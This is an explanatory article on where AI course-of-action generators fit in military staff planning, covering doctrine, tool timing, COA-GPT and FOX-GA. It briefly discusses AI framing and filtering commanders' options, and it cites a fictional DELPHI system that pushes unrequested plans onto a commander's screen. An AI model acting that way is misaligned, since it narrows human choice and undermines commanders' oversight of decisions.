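# Where AI course-of-action generators sit in military staff planning

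## How a military staff develops courses of action

A course of action (COA) is one possible way for a military force to accomplish a mission. It states which units do what, where, when and why. In most headquarters, a staff of officers gathers information, drafts one or more COAs, checks them and recommends one. The commander then decides, and the staff writes the orders. A COA generator is software that proposes COAs from a description of the mission, the terrain and the forces.

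Most of the newer generators use a language model, a program trained on very large amounts of text to predict what comes next, which lets it answer a question, summarize a document or draft a plan on request. An agent is a language model set up to carry out a task in several steps, often with tools or data of its own, such as maps or a simulation. Both are recent additions to a planning routine that is decades old.

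### The seven steps

The US Army calls its planning routine the military decision-making process (MDMP). The current edition of its manual, FM 5-0, *Planning and Orders Production*, dates from November 2024. The seven steps have changed little since 1999, when *A Recognitional Planning Model*, by Schmitt and Klein, listed the same ones.

1. Receipt of mission. A higher headquarters sends down an order, or the commander sees a new task coming. The staff collects maps, orders and up-to-date figures on its own forces. The commander gives first instructions and divides up the available time, and subordinate units get a warning order, a short notice that lets them start preparing.
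2. Mission analysis. The staff takes the higher order and the intelligence picture and works out what the problem, tasks, limits and enemy are. Out of this come a mission statement, the commander's intent (a short account of the purpose and the desired end result) and guidance for the options.
3. COA development. With those in hand, the staff produces a sketch and a written statement for each option. The customary number is three.
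4. COA analysis, or wargaming. The staff plays each option through move by move against an expected enemy response. It comes away with corrected options, a list of the decisions the commander will probably face, and a synchronization matrix, which is a table showing what every unit does at each stage.
5. COA comparison. The staff rates the wargamed options against set criteria, such as speed or risk, and arrives at a recommendation.
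6. COA approval. The commander picks an option, alters it or sends the staff back to work.
7. Orders production. The staff turns the approved option into an order that subordinate units can carry out.

Each step depends on the product of the one before. In *Staff Processes in LSCO Part III*, a paper on how Army divisions plan for large-scale combat, Harrell (2026) criticizes divisions for squeezing COA development and COA analysis into a single meeting, because nobody can wargame an option that the planners have not finished writing.

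When several services plan together, they use the joint planning process in JP 5-0, the joint manual. Its seven steps, from planning initiation to plan or order development, closely parallel the Army's seven. The Lightning Press' *Joint Planning Process (JPP)* places initiation and mission analysis within a larger planning function called "strategic guidance", and the four steps from COA development to COA approval within another called "concept development". Joint headquarters often plan for a whole region, and over far longer periods than a brigade gets.

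Marine Corps University's *1-48 MCPP Flow* lists six steps in the Marine Corps process: problem framing, COA development, COA wargame, COA comparison and decision, orders development, and transition. The Marines combine comparison and approval in one step and make the handover from planners to executors a separate step. They also emphasize the commander's role more at the start. The Marine Corps Association's *MCPP References* (2019) describes problem framing as a design effort that the commander drives and the staff supports.

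### Who writes the options, and within what limits

COA development can fall to very few people. Harrell reports that in an Army division it is usually done by the plans cell, which has nine authorized posts, and that the rest of the staff may not give the result enough time or scrutiny. Scott (2024), in *Building a Unit Planning Standard Operating Procedure (PSOP)*, finds that inexperience in a battalion typically leads to a single primary planner, who concentrates on movement and maneuver. Other officers are supposed to contribute what they know about their own fields, such as supply or intelligence. The Army handbook *Military Decisionmaking Process*, from the Center for Army Lessons Learned, has them track information in those fields throughout planning and assess how it affects the options. Marine training involves more people in the first ideas, and Marine Corps University's *4-40 COA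 Essentials* tells each student to write down initial COA ideas for the planning session.

Before the staff sketches any courses of action, the commander narrows the options by giving guidance on what they should achieve, include or avoid. The Marine Corps Association's *Marine Corps Planning Web*, a quick reference for planners, groups this guidance with matters such as the form of maneuver, deception and how much risk to accept. In *Planning*, Pitts (2025), a retired colonel who teaches tactics at the Army's staff college, says that Army commanders should give guidance three times: when the order from higher headquarters arrives, at the end of mission analysis, and again before their own order becomes final, although not all commanders do so.

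Pitts gives an example of how a unit's hardest problem shapes the options its staff considers. A unit has to take an objective behind a thick belt of obstacles watched by an enemy anti-tank platoon. Because the unit has an engineer company to clear a lane, its hardest problem is the anti-tank platoon, and the commander tells the staff to build the maneuver around suppressing or destroying it. Without the engineers, the hardest problem would be getting through the obstacles, even against the same enemy. The staff might then consider options that avoid closing on the objective, or ask higher headquarters for more help. A planner or program working from the first set of guidance would have little reason to propose either.

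Every option then has to pass five tests. The examples in the table all concern an invented brigade with bridging equipment for one site. Its orders are to cross a river by night and hold a ridge on the far side until a second brigade has passed through.

| Test | Meaning | An option that fails |
|---|---|---|
| Suitable | It accomplishes the mission and stays within the commander's guidance | The brigade shells the ridge all night and never crosses |
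| Feasible | The force has the time, space and resources for it | The brigade bridges the river at two sites at once |
| Acceptable | The likely gain justifies the cost and risk | A frontal assault takes the ridge but costs half the infantry, although a lightly defended crossing lies nearby |
| Distinguishable | It differs significantly from the other options | The brigade crosses at the same site with the same lead battalion as in option one, and only the reserve waits somewhere else |
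| Complete | It covers all the tasks from start to finish | The brigade reaches the ridge, with no plan for holding it or for bringing up ammunition |

Joint planners say "adequate" where the Army says "suitable".

Four of the tests apply to each option by itself, but distinguishability applies to the whole set of courses of action the staff considers before the commander chooses. It is also the easiest test to satisfy on paper. Drawing on experience of teaching the MDMP, Brender (2025), in *Risk-Decision Methodology*, reports that planners often struggle to make their options distinguishable. Brender recommends starting during mission analysis, when planners list the main threats to the mission and more than one broad way to counter each. Enemy air defenses, for instance, might be suppressed with artillery fire or distracted by a deception, and each counter can become the basis of a different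 plan. If planners can think of only one counter, they have limited their options before COA development begins.

The commander sets criteria for choosing among the courses of action that pass the tests, and in Marine practice does so before the war game. In Marine Corps University's *4-58 COA Eval Criteria*, for example, the commander names tempo, risk, supply, political considerations, the enemy's main sources of strength and friendly casualties. Setting the criteria early makes it harder for a staff to choose them afterward to favor the option it prefers.

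### When time is short

All this takes hours that a unit in contact with the enemy may not have. The 2022 edition of FM 5-0, as Pitts cites it, proposes spending 30 percent of the available time on mission analysis and 20 percent on COA development. Army units also customarily leave two-thirds of the total time to their subordinate units for planning. A battalion that learns of its mission 24 hours ahead would therefore keep eight hours, with two hours and 24 minutes for mission analysis and 96 minutes for writing options, or roughly half an hour for each of three options. A division has more people but also more to coordinate, and Harrell estimates that a properly manned plans cell needs about two days for the full process.

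Marine expeditionary units use a compressed version of the same six steps. According to The Lightning Press' *r2p2 rapid response planning process*, a unit using it should be able to plan and begin certain tasks within six hours. It works best for routine missions, where the unit has trained well and already has standing procedures.

Army commanders can shorten the MDMP by asking for fewer options or less detail. At the extreme, the commander directs a single option. The staff still develops it and should still wargame it, but skips the comparison step because there are no alternatives. This saves a great deal of time but bases the plan on one person's first judgment. Whether this is wise depends on the commander. Pitts points out that commanders are the most experienced people in their formations but may have little experience of the particular terrain, mission or kind of unit.

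Planning can be much faster when a staff doesn't develop several options. Schmitt and Klein describe a division-level planning cell of four officers who produced a change to an existing order in 35 minutes. The officers saw at once how the plan had to change, worked on that one option, and corrected inconsistencies while drawing the graphics and writing the text.

### What staffs do in practice

The directed option is supposed to be an exception for emergencies, but observers have found staffs doing something close to it even when the procedure calls for three options.

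The best-known research on this comes from Gary Klein, a psychologist who studied how experienced people decide under pressure. *Strategies of Decision Making* (Klein, 1989) describes a five-hour exercise of an Army brigade planning staff. Observers counted 27 decisions and estimated that about 20 of them took less than a minute each. They saw signs of people comparing options in only one of the 27.

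In one of the 27, for example, the group instead pursued one idea until it failed and then moved to the next. The operations officer wanted to slow an enemy advance by mining a choke point on a wooded road. Colleagues objected that the mines would be useless without artillery, which nobody could direct onto that spot. Somebody suggested scatterable mines, but those do not work among trees. The officer only then turned to a site in the open.

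Klein calls this a recognition-primed decision. An experienced person recognizes a familiar kind of situation, and a typical response comes to mind. The person imagines carrying it out, fixes any problems, and moves to the next most typical response if the problems can't be fixed. The person takes the first option that works, which may not be the best one. Klein studied more than 150 experienced decision makers, including tank platoon leaders and fire commanders, and found that they made roughly 50 to 80 percent of even their non-routine decisions this way. The rate could fall to 40 percent for novices.

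Choosing a site for mines is a much smaller decision than choosing a course of action, and decisions that take under a minute are presumably smaller still. The count therefore shows how people think in a planning session, but it is weaker evidence about the three sketches presented to the commander.

Schmitt and Klein observed Army, Navy and Marine command posts, from battalion level up to the headquarters that runs a joint air campaign. They report that planners generally recognized their preferred course of action (COA) very quickly, and often produced two inadequate ones as "fillers" to comply with the instruction to consider three. Planners also formed a rough COA while they were still working out the mission, and used it to understand the mission. If that is typical, a generator that delivers its options at the start of COA development, the third step, may reach planners who already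 have a favorite. The findings also mean that a staff can fix on its first idea without software, which provides a baseline for judging any claim that planners anchor on machine output.

A quarter of a century later, Brender describes the same habit in nearly the same terms, writing that staffs are used to producing a directed option "with two throwaways". Brender and Schmitt and Klein agree on this even though Brender wants to preserve the comparison of options and Schmitt and Klein want to abandon it. Both works rely on the judgment of experienced observers. Neither includes a count of how many option sets contained real alternatives and how many contained one plan and padding, so the evidence can't support a percentage.

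Whether a staff should routinely develop three courses of action is disputed. Schmitt and Klein would stop asking for three. In their model, the commander settles on a tentative concept early, and the staff improves it continuously and considers an alternative if one turns up that might be better. They argue that staffs developing several options in parallel tend not to improve them before the comparison. They also cite an earlier study of a Marine regimental command post in which the commander produced better options than the staff, in a fraction of the time. One objection is that a late failure would force everyone to start over. Schmitt and Klein reply that the first option rarely fails outright, and that writing a second one after a failure still takes less time than fully developing several.

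Brender replies, in effect, that the losing options are still useful. A workable plan can become a branch plan, for use if circumstances change, or a deception plan, which the enemy finds believable because it could have worked. This holds only if the losing options were serious plans. Army staffs seem to be short of fallback plans. The Center for Army Lessons Learned's *FY 24 Mission Command Training Program Key Observations* (2025), which covers four large division and corps exercises, lists under-developed branch plans among the gaps in decision-making, though it does not attribute them to weak sets of options.

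Experience probably matters more to this dispute than either side acknowledges. Recognition works for people who have seen many similar situations. Klein says that comparing options suits novices, experienced people facing something new, and problems where the planners must justify the choice to others or reconcile people who disagree. He adds that letting inexperienced people "shoot from the hip" is risky. Pitts observed battalions in training and found that their staffs had invariably just formed and were going through the MDMP for the first or second time. Such a staff has few familiar cases to draw on, but it may fix on one plan anyway.

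The later steps do not reliably make up for a thin set of options. Schmitt and Klein never saw a war game eliminate a course of action (COA), and took this to mean that staffs discard flawed plans earlier. Another possible explanation is that staffs skip the war game or are too tired to do it properly. In the battalions that Pitts describes, it usually takes place in the middle of the night, and the participants soon resort to answering "no change". Harrell reports that division staffs in most of the Army's large simulated exercises tend to skip COA analysis altogether and publish a plan that is still only a concept.

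Pitts also tells of an airborne battalion that had written its order for seizing an airfield weeks in advance. The order covered the parachute drop in detail, but the rest amounted to a route to the airfield and a circle around it. Afterwards, Pitts gave the commander and staff time to draw the plan they wished they had carried out, starting from the commander's guidance. They produced a much better plan in 15 minutes. They had the benefit of hindsight, but the same people had not produced a plan that good in weeks of planning.

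In 1999, Schmitt and Klein saw promise in using computers for the detailed work that follows the choice of a concept, such as dividing up forces and working out timings, and for producing the order itself. They thought planning tools were unsuitable for generating the course of action, because that step needed creativity that no procedure could replace. They were writing about a very different kind of software, and developers of language-model prototypes such as COA-GPT have since tried to automate that step.

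## What it means for a tool to run before, alongside or after the planners

A staff with a COA generator has to decide when to run it and when to look at the output. The main choices are before, alongside or after COA development, the step in which the staff writes its options. The three terms refer to that step unless a sentence names another.

A tool runs *before* the planners when it gives them options before they have written any of their own. It runs *alongside* them when the planners and the tool both produce options in the same period. The planners may work separately from the tool and compare results at the end, or they may consult it as they write. A tool runs *after* the planners when it tests, criticizes or fills in options they have already written.

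The definition of "before" depends on when the tool's options reach the staff. A tool that finishes in seconds but whose output stays in a locked folder until the planners are done has worked alongside them, as a separate team. The definition also counts written options rather than private preferences, because other people can check what is written. Schmitt and Klein found that planners often have a favorite in mind while they are still working out the mission, so a tool can run before the planners and still deliver its options after they have privately made up their minds. An option counts as written once a planner has put down, however roughly, which units do what, where, when and why.

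### Four bridges, planned four ways

Suppose a brigade has one tank battalion and two infantry battalions. It must take a road junction on the far side of a river by dawn, and the river has four bridges, numbered from north to south.

- Bridge 1 is strong and unguarded, but using it adds a three-hour detour.
- Bridge 2 leads straight to the junction, and an enemy company holds it.
- Bridge 3 is a railway bridge that will carry soldiers on foot but no tanks.
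- Bridge 4 has a hole in its deck that the brigade's engineers could repair in most of a night.

The planners have from 18:00 to 20:00 to write options. The table shows their work under each placement, with a row for each form of "alongside".

| Placement | Who writes what, in order | What the planners had seen from the tool as they wrote | What the commander chooses from |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before | At 18:00 the tool writes three options: attack Bridge 2, drive around by Bridge 1, repair Bridge 4. The planners correct them and add a fourth, which sends infantry over Bridge 3. | All three of its options | Three machine options with human corrections, and one option that people wrote after reading them |
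| Alongside, as separate teams | The planners write three options in one room while the tool writes three on a computer in another. At 20:00 an officer puts the six together and removes duplicates. | Nothing | Up to six options, none written with knowledge of the other team's work |
| Alongside, on call | The planners write an attack on Bridge 2. At 18:40 they ask the tool how they might use Bridge 3, turn its answer into a second option, and then write a third. | Nothing for the first option, and the tool's answer for the other two | Three options of mixed origin |
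| After | The planners write three options by 20:00. The tool plays them against an enemy response, finds that one needs the engineers in two places at once, and fills in the timings. The planners revise. | Nothing while they wrote, and its criticism while they revised | Three human options with machine-made tests and timings |

In every row, the planners have seen all the machine's output by the time the commander chooses a course of action. The rows differ in what the planners had seen earlier, which nobody can tell from three finished sketches. A commander who wants to know has to ask the staff or require them to label each option with its origin and the time of its first draft.

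The research prototypes COA-GPT and Agent Network belong in the first row. *Beyond AI advice* (2026) examines a non-military method similar to the separate-team arrangement, in which a person and an AI judge the same case independently and a second person decides when they disagree. It contrasts this with the more familiar setup in which the AI advises one person, who accepts or rejects the advice. Disagreement is easy to spot in those cases because each judgment is either right or wrong, but it is not easy to spot between courses of action. If two plans both cross at Bridge 2 but have different battalions leading, an officer has to judge whether they are really one option.

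### Four questions that need separate answers

Knowing that a headquarters "uses AI in planning" tells an outsider almost nothing about the order of work. Four questions do:

1. Which planning step does the tool enter?
2. At that step, do people or the tool write first?
3. Do people see the machine's output before they finish their own?
4. Who approves the result?

An older scheme, from Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000), gives a rough guide to the planning step. It divides automatable functions into acquiring information, analyzing it, selecting a decision or action, and carrying the action out. For the brigade, these might be counting the guards on Bridge 2, estimating how much weight Bridge 3 can bear, proposing a crossing, and sending the orders. A COA generator falls mainly under selecting an action. The four functions match the steps of the MDMP only loosely, because a staff analyzes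 information at nearly every step.

One system may also enter several steps, and whether it runs before, alongside or after the planners can differ at each. Park, Shim and Kim (2026), in *Architecture of an AI-Based Automated Course of Action Generation System*, propose software that would carry out mission analysis, COA development, COA analysis and COA selection. The order can vary even with a simple wargaming tool. The planners write the options first, but the tool may then play them through before the planners do, and the planners may never do so themselves.

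Research on individual decisions usually doesn't separate who writes first, the person or the tool, from when the person sees the tool's output. *Towards the New XAI* (Le, Miller and colleagues, 2024) describes two common workflows. In an AI-first workflow, the person receives a recommendation and decides whether to accept it. In a human-first workflow, the person must make a provisional decision before receiving one. Those two labels are enough for one person at one screen, but they can be inadequate in a headquarters. The tool may draft its bridge options at 18:00 and the chief of staff may hold them back until 20:00, so the tool has written first but the planners haven't yet seen its options. Or the planners may sketch the attack on Bridge 2, look at the tool's three options, and then write the rest of their own. In that case the planners wrote first, but they wrote most of their options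 after seeing the tool's.

Radiology has official terms for when a doctor sees software's marks on a scan. *Clinical Performance Assessment* (2022), guidance from the FDA, the US medical regulator, covers software that marks possible abnormalities. When the software is a "second reader", the doctor interprets the scan alone and sees the marks immediately afterward. In "concurrent" reading, the marks are available throughout. The software and its marks can be identical in both cases, but the FDA lists this timing among the factors that may affect how well doctors perform. It advises developers to test a device the way they intend doctors to use it.

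Experiments on AI advice often control when a person sees the advice. *More Isn't Always Better* (2026) uses a standard three-stage procedure in which a person makes a prediction, sees the AI's advice and then makes a final prediction. Comparing the two predictions measures how much the person relied on the advice. A mathematical model in *When is using AI the rational choice?* (2025) includes an "anchor weight" that pulls the final judgment toward the machine's recommendation, but only when the person saw the recommendation before judging. A planning staff leaves no comparable first answer unless somebody saves its early sketches, and without them nobody can measure how much the planners changed their ideas after seeing the tool's output.

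### What "human in the loop" leaves open

The commander approves the plan in all four versions of the river crossing, so a spokesperson could truthfully say that a human was in the loop each time.

The phrase "in the loop" has a fairly settled core meaning. *Synthesized Command & Control* (2026), a Breaking Defense opinion article by Elise Annett and James Giordano, researchers at the US National Defense University, uses it for people who approve or veto every significant action by the AI, and uses "on the loop" for people who watch the system and step in when they choose or when someone calls on them. Both terms describe power over an output that already exists, so they don't indicate whether the planners wrote anything themselves or what they had read before doing so.

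In their proposal, Park and colleagues insist that final authority must always rest with human commanders, and they want the software to explain its recommendations. They do not specify whether the staff would write its own options before seeing the machine's. Two armies could therefore follow the proposal but run the tool at different points in planning, which would put them in different rows of the table.

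Several writers worry about this gap. *Losing the Loop* (Annett and Giordano, 2026) charts levels of autonomy and places tools that shape courses of action at a level it calls advisory. According to the chart, people keep primary authority at that level, but framing effects begin before they deliberate. A Royal Australian Air Force teaching page similarly warns that AI can filter options until leaders are approving outcomes they never properly examined. Both sources describe how AI could narrow commanders' choices. Annett and Giordano cite early deployments in intelligence work as support but give no figures, so their chart is more useful as a list of things to check than as evidence that those choices have narrowed.

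More approvals would only partly help. A commander could approve the problem statement, the list of options and the war game in turn, and the staff could still have read the tool's options first each time. According to the Breaking Defense article, requiring approval at every intermediate step also loses much of the speed that makes AI attractive. Decision logs, which Annett and Giordano recommend in *Losing the Loop*, look more useful for this purpose, provided they record when each person first opened the tool's output as well as who signed.

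### A tool that writes the problem but no options

The definitions work well enough for a program that writes complete courses of action, but some tools never write one. The brigade's tool might write the problem statement and the evaluation criteria, while people write every option. Small Wars Journal's *Enhancing Mission Analysis* (2026) describes a trial at the Army's staff college in which AI agents wrote a problem statement and evaluation criteria in parallel with a human staff.

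If the brigade's planners read the tool's problem statement before drafting their own, the tool runs before them at mission analysis. It doesn't run before, alongside or after them at COA development, because it doesn't propose courses of action.

That classification follows from the definitions, but it understates the tool's influence. Somebody might propose starting with infantry on the railway bridge if the problem statement requires the brigade to take the junction by dawn, but probably not if it requires the tank battalion to be first across by dawn. The Center for Army Lessons Learned's handbook on the MDMP warns that early errors become more of a problem as planning continues. The warning is about inexperienced staffs, but a bad problem statement does the same damage when a tool writes it.

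A tool that proposes evaluation criteria can run before or after the planners, depending on when it proposes them. The Marine Corps Association's quick reference lists the criteria among the results of COA development, when the sketches already exist. A tool that proposes them at that point helps test options the staff has drafted, so it runs after the planners. If it proposes the same criteria during mission analysis, it runs before the planners and influences options that nobody has written yet.

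A related kind of tool supplies evidence without a recommendation. Le and colleagues tested one with people judging whether a house would sell for a low, medium or high price. The program hid its own prediction and showed the evidence for and against each price range. A version for the brigade might list the arguments for and against each bridge, and it would run alongside the planners if they consulted it while writing. But planners have to invent their options rather than choose from three, as the participants did. A list organized by bridge leaves out the plan that uses two bridges at once, so whoever draws up the list has already done part of the work of writing the options.

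### A commander who gives detailed guidance first

The commander tells the staff to capture Bridge 2 intact, keep the tanks off the southern road and accept a later start if it saves lives. The tool then writes three options, which the planners read before writing their own. The tool runs before the planners even though the commander spoke first, because commander's guidance is a normal input to COA development, whether people or software do the drafting.

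Now suppose the commander says that the first infantry battalion will cross Bridge 3 on foot at 02:00 and seize Bridge 2 from behind, so that the tanks can cross and reach the junction by dawn. This is a course of action because it specifies units, actions, places, times and purpose. A tool that adds the supply plan and detailed timings is filling in an option that a person devised, so it runs after the planners.

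Much real guidance will fall between these two, and the definitions set no exact point at which guidance becomes an option. One workable test is to give the guidance to two competent planners separately. If they draw much the same sketch, the commander has in effect written the option.

Annett and Giordano would put the guidance into the software itself. A weighting function would act on an AI agent's range of possible behavior. It would preserve what changes slowly, such as the commander's intent and policy limits, and strengthen or weaken quick reactions according to the circumstances. People would then have influence well before a final veto, but the scheme would not change the order of drafting or what the planners see. The article gives no worked example of how an instruction such as "capture the bridge intact" would become a set of weights, and that translation seems to be the hard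 part.

### A tool that never stops updating

Suppose the tool posts three options at 18:00, and a planner rewrites one of them at 18:30. At 18:50 a drone spots guards on Bridge 3, so the tool redrafts everything and the planner starts correcting the new version. By 20:00 it no longer makes sense to say that either the tool or the planner wrote first.

Designers have such systems in mind. Park and colleagues' software would continuously update its map of the enemy and test courses of action against the latest version. IAPS's *AI Decision Support Systems*, an analysis of the risks of military AI, describes a hypothetical targeting analyst who requests strike options and has the system regenerate them when the target prepares to move. Because this analyst requests options but doesn't write any, the tool runs before the analyst rather than alongside.

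For the brigade, the best approach is to divide the work into planning cycles and look at the start of each one. Regular headquarters meetings already provide dividing points. Harrell notes that a division's daily update brief works like a fresh mission analysis, and that its plans working group develops courses of action. In the brigade's first cycle, the tool's options arrived before any human ones, so it ran before the planners.

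The definitions are harder to apply after the first planning cycle. The planners may write first on the second evening, but they remember what the tool proposed on the first. When doctors read the same scans twice, the FDA recommends at least four weeks between sessions so that memory does not bias the result, but a brigade may have only a few hours between cycles. From the second cycle on, "alongside, on call" is usually the more accurate label, even when the planners write first.

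### One officer with a chatbot

Six planners are working at a map, with one option already drawn. The supply officer quietly describes the problem to a chatbot and a minute later suggests sending infantry over the railway bridge. The group likes the idea and draws it.

The tool ran alongside the planners, on call, because it contributed while the staff was writing. But the definitions cover the staff as a single reader, and here only the supply officer saw the chatbot's output. The other five thought they were hearing a colleague's suggestion, and they may question it less or more than they would a chatbot's. If the supply officer had asked the chatbot before the meeting and opened the session with its answer, the tool would have run before the planners without five of the six knowing.

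This also matters in experiments, where a "human" team is free of machine influence only if the organizers make sure of it. In the staff-college trial, the human staff had some AI support, though it was minimal.

The commander could also be the one who sees the output early. In a fictional scene in Military Strategy Magazine, a planning system called DELPHI fills a commander's screen with pre-drafted courses of action that nobody requested. If that happened at the river, the commander might see a machine-written attack on Bridge 2 at 18:00 while the planners, who had seen nothing, worked on their own options. The tool would be running alongside the planners as a separate team, but the commander would see its output before theirs, so it could influence both the guidance they received and the final choice. A record of the order of work would therefore need a separate entry for the commander.

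## Tools that write the first options

COA-GPT is the best documented of the tools that give planners options before they have written any. Goecks and Waytowich (2024), in *COA-GPT*, reproduce the instructions they gave the language model, so a reader can follow a plan from the prompt to the end of a simulated battle. They built the prototype at the US Army's research laboratory in Aberdeen, Maryland, to speed up COA development.

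### From prompt to plan

Goecks and Waytowich used OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo, or GPT-4 Vision when they also wanted to supply a picture of the map. They did not train their own model, and put all the military material into the text sent with each request.

That text begins with the system prompt, a standing instruction that gives the model the role of assistant to a military commander. The commander describes the mission, the terrain and the forces on both sides. The model then writes as many courses of action as the commander wants, and the commander revises them and picks a favorite. A user could paste in a plan the staff had already drawn up, but the prompt has no instructions for handling one.

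The prompt contains very little doctrine. In five sentences, it lists six forms of maneuver (such as envelopment and penetration), four offensive tasks and three defensive tasks, but doesn't define any of them. Any information the model has about how a force carries out an envelopment comes from its general training.

For each COA, the model fills in a template with a name, a short overview and one command for every friendly unit. The overview has to explain why the plan is feasible, acceptable, suitable and distinguishable from the others. Under the prompt, a COA is complete once every unit has a command, which is a much weaker test than the doctrinal one. A unit can be given only two commands: move to a point on the map and fight whatever it meets on the way, or go after a particular enemy unit. It follows its command until the battle ends or somebody issues a new COA.

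The model gets its facts from the commander's request. In the published test, the mission was to cross from the west side of a river to the east "via multiple bridges", destroy all hostile forces and seize an objective in a far corner of the map. The request listed four bridges with their coordinates, and every unit on both sides with its type and exact position. The order to use multiple bridges settled part of the plan before the model wrote anything, because it meant the force couldn't mass at one.

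The program draws the course of action as arrows on a map, with a short summary. The user types corrections in ordinary language, and the model rewrites the plan. Once the commander approves the plan, a simulator runs it several times and reports the score and the losses on each side.

In that procedure, the war game comes after the decision, which reverses the Army's usual order. Goecks and Waytowich present COA-GPT as a way to develop and analyze options at the same time, and a staff could presumably run the simulator before the decision, but the workflow they describe runs it afterward.

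### The TigerClaw test

The test used Operation TigerClaw, a scenario that Army researchers had built as a custom map in the strategy game StarCraft II. Sixteen friendly units (nine armor, three mechanized infantry, two aviation, one mortar and one reconnaissance) faced 17 enemy units. The game's standard AI controlled the enemy units, which moved to fixed positions at the three main crossings and opened fire when a friendly unit came within range. One enemy aviation unit flew a fixed patrol.

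A plan earned 10 points for each friendly unit that advanced over a bridge and 10 for each enemy unit it destroyed. It lost 10 for each friendly unit destroyed and 10 for each retreat across a bridge. Reaching the objective earned nothing. A tank unit that crossed a bridge, destroyed one enemy unit and was then destroyed added a net 10 points.

Goecks and Waytowich compared COA-GPT with a human expert and with programs that used reinforcement learning, a method in which software learns by trial and error from a score.

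| Contender | How it fought | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning | Controlled each unit throughout the battle | Lower mean score than text-only COA-GPT |
| Reinforcement learning with a curriculum | The same, after a training program built from one human demonstration and 112,000 simulated battles | Best earlier AI method, but a lower mean score than text-only COA-GPT |
| COA-GPT, text only | One command per unit at the start | Higher mean score than every earlier AI method, even without human comments |
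| COA-GPT, text and map image | One command per unit at the start | About level with the earlier methods, and above them after human comments |
| Human expert | Mouse and keyboard throughout 15 games | Highest mean score, fewest friendly losses, most enemy losses |

The best version of COA-GPT had a mean score 3.4 percent below the expert's. It needed only seconds to write a plan for a new map or enemy, while the reinforcement-learning programs would need retraining.

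The expert, though, could react during the battle, pulling a tank back when things went wrong, while COA-GPT could not change its plan after writing it. That made the contest harder for COA-GPT. No human wrote a plan under the same rules, so nobody knows how well a captain given a map and ten minutes would have scored.

All versions of COA-GPT lost more friendly units than the other contenders. Goecks and Waytowich suggest that the fixed commands may be the reason. This is plausible, but they did not test it, for example by making the expert play with fixed commands too. The plans themselves may also have caused some of the losses.

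For each version of COA-GPT, the researchers generated five COAs and ran each one ten times, for a total of 50 battles. They point out that StarCraft II is mostly deterministic, so the variation in the scores came from differences among the plans. As a test of planning, the experiment therefore had closer to five observations per version than 50, all on one map.

### Whose plan was it?

To keep the comparison fair, Goecks and Waytowich gave every plan in the versions with human feedback the same two comments. The first was "Make sure both our aviation units directly engage the enemy aviation unit." The second was an instruction to send only the scout to the northernmost bridge and to split all other units except the aviation into two groups that would advance on the two enemy artillery units.

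Together, the comments gave all 16 units a task. The first covered two aviation units, and the second covered the scout and the remaining 13. The model still had to divide the 13 into groups and write the commands, but a person had already supplied most of a course of action. The scores after the second comment therefore mainly show how well COA-GPT turns a commander's plan into orders, which is useful in a tool that runs after the planners have done their work. The versions without feedback are better evidence of how well COA-GPT generates first options.

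The comments raised the mean score and narrowed the spread, and Goecks and Waytowich count both as improvements. But if the spread came from differences among the plans, the narrower spread may mean that identical comments made the plans more alike, though two different plans can earn the same score. More similar plans would suit a commander who wants one dependable plan but not a staff trying to produce three real alternatives.

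The test used a generation prompt for "a single military course of action", so it did not examine sets of alternatives. The template required each COA to differ significantly from the others, but with one COA per request there were no others to compare. The paper describes COA-GPT as offering several options, but also lists presenting multiple options as a possible later adaptation. Schmitt and Klein found that human staffs padded a favorite plan with two inadequate ones, and this experiment can't rule out that COA-GPT would do the same.

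No planning staff took part either, and nobody wrote options before or after seeing the model's. The results therefore don't show how COA-GPT changes the options planners come up with.

### How FOX-GA kept its options apart

A program from the 1990s dealt more directly with the problem of similar options. *FOX-GA*, a 1998 paper by Hayes and Schlabach, describes this planning tool for brigades and smaller units. After receiving its mission, the staff identified a handful of likely enemy courses of action. The program then searched for friendly courses of action that did well against them.

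The program used a genetic algorithm, a search method modeled on natural selection. It wrote each COA as a string of 36 bits encoding ten features, such as the arrangement of the units and the use of the reserve. About 45 billion valid COAs were possible. The program began with a random population, combined pairs of COAs into new ones, made occasional random changes and kept the best results for the next generation. It usually found good plans within 50 generations and its best ones after 200 to 300.

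A simple wargaming program scored each plan by playing it against six typical enemy COAs and averaging the results. Users could choose between two scoring rules, one based on the balance of losses and one that also counted terrain gained or lost. Because the simulation left out most of the detail of a real battle, FOX-GA could assess 3,000 plans a minute. Hayes and Schlabach estimate that a staff needs 10 to 15 minutes to wargame one friendly COA against one enemy COA by hand, so playing a single plan against all six would take at least an hour.

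Ordinary genetic algorithms tend to produce near-copies of the best solution. Officers wanted options with different trade-offs, so Hayes and Schlabach added a rule called fixed niching. It sorted plans into families by how they distributed units among the avenues of approach, the corridors along which a force can advance. Hayes and Schlabach defined the families themselves because they worried that families found by the algorithm would make no sense to officers.

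FOX-GA's rule worked on four plans at a time, two parents and their two children. It kept the best plan and the best one from a different family. Suppose the four score 90, 88, 85 and 60. The first three all send two battalions north and two south, while the last sends one north and three south. An ordinary algorithm would keep the plans that scored 90 and 88, but FOX-GA would keep those that scored 90 and 60. This preserved variety, but a weak plan could survive in place of a strong variant of the best one.

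The rule encouraged variety but didn't guarantee it. Because it compared only four plans at a time, two groups could each keep a plan from the same family. In tests, FOX-GA produced plans from 23 families, while a rival search method using the same simulator produced plans from 45. Hayes and Schlabach still preferred FOX-GA because it found better plans within any family, and they thought officers would rather choose from fewer good plans than from many mediocre ones. That is reasonable, although plans were judged good or mediocre by their results in the simulator.

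FOX-GA showed the user 10 to 20 plans, and the user picked three to five to develop further. This is a much larger first set than a staff normally writes, and choosing from it gave people real work to do, although the machine had made all the plans. The tested version handled only one scenario, a brigade attacking a battalion, and the detailed evaluation with users was still to come. Work on the program continued for some years. *Distributed course-of-action planning using genetic algorithms, XML, and JMS* (Ruda, Burge and colleagues, 2001) describes a version that could run across a network.

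COA-GPT has no equivalent of fixed niching. Its model has to explain in the overview why a plan is distinguishable, but a model can write such an explanation for almost any plan. A developer could combine the two approaches by having a language model write 20 plans and discarding any that repeat another plan's arrangement of units.

### An early test with service members

FOX-GA's companion program, Weasel, listed possible enemy courses of action for FOX-GA to plan against. In *Weasel*, Hayes, Larson and Ravinder tested the program with 18 Air Force and Army personnel. It is a rare study in which researchers varied when military people saw a machine's options.

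Each participant worked through three scenarios using three methods. In one method, participants wrote their own set of enemy COAs, then saw Weasel's set and chose between the two. In another, they wrote their own set, saw Weasel's, and could then revise. In the third, they saw Weasel's set before writing their own and were allowed to copy from it. Two experienced evaluators scored every set from 1 to 10.

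Weasel raised the average scores. The gain came from the 13 participants with less than six years of experience, who scored nearly as high as the experts with its help. The experts' scores did not change significantly.

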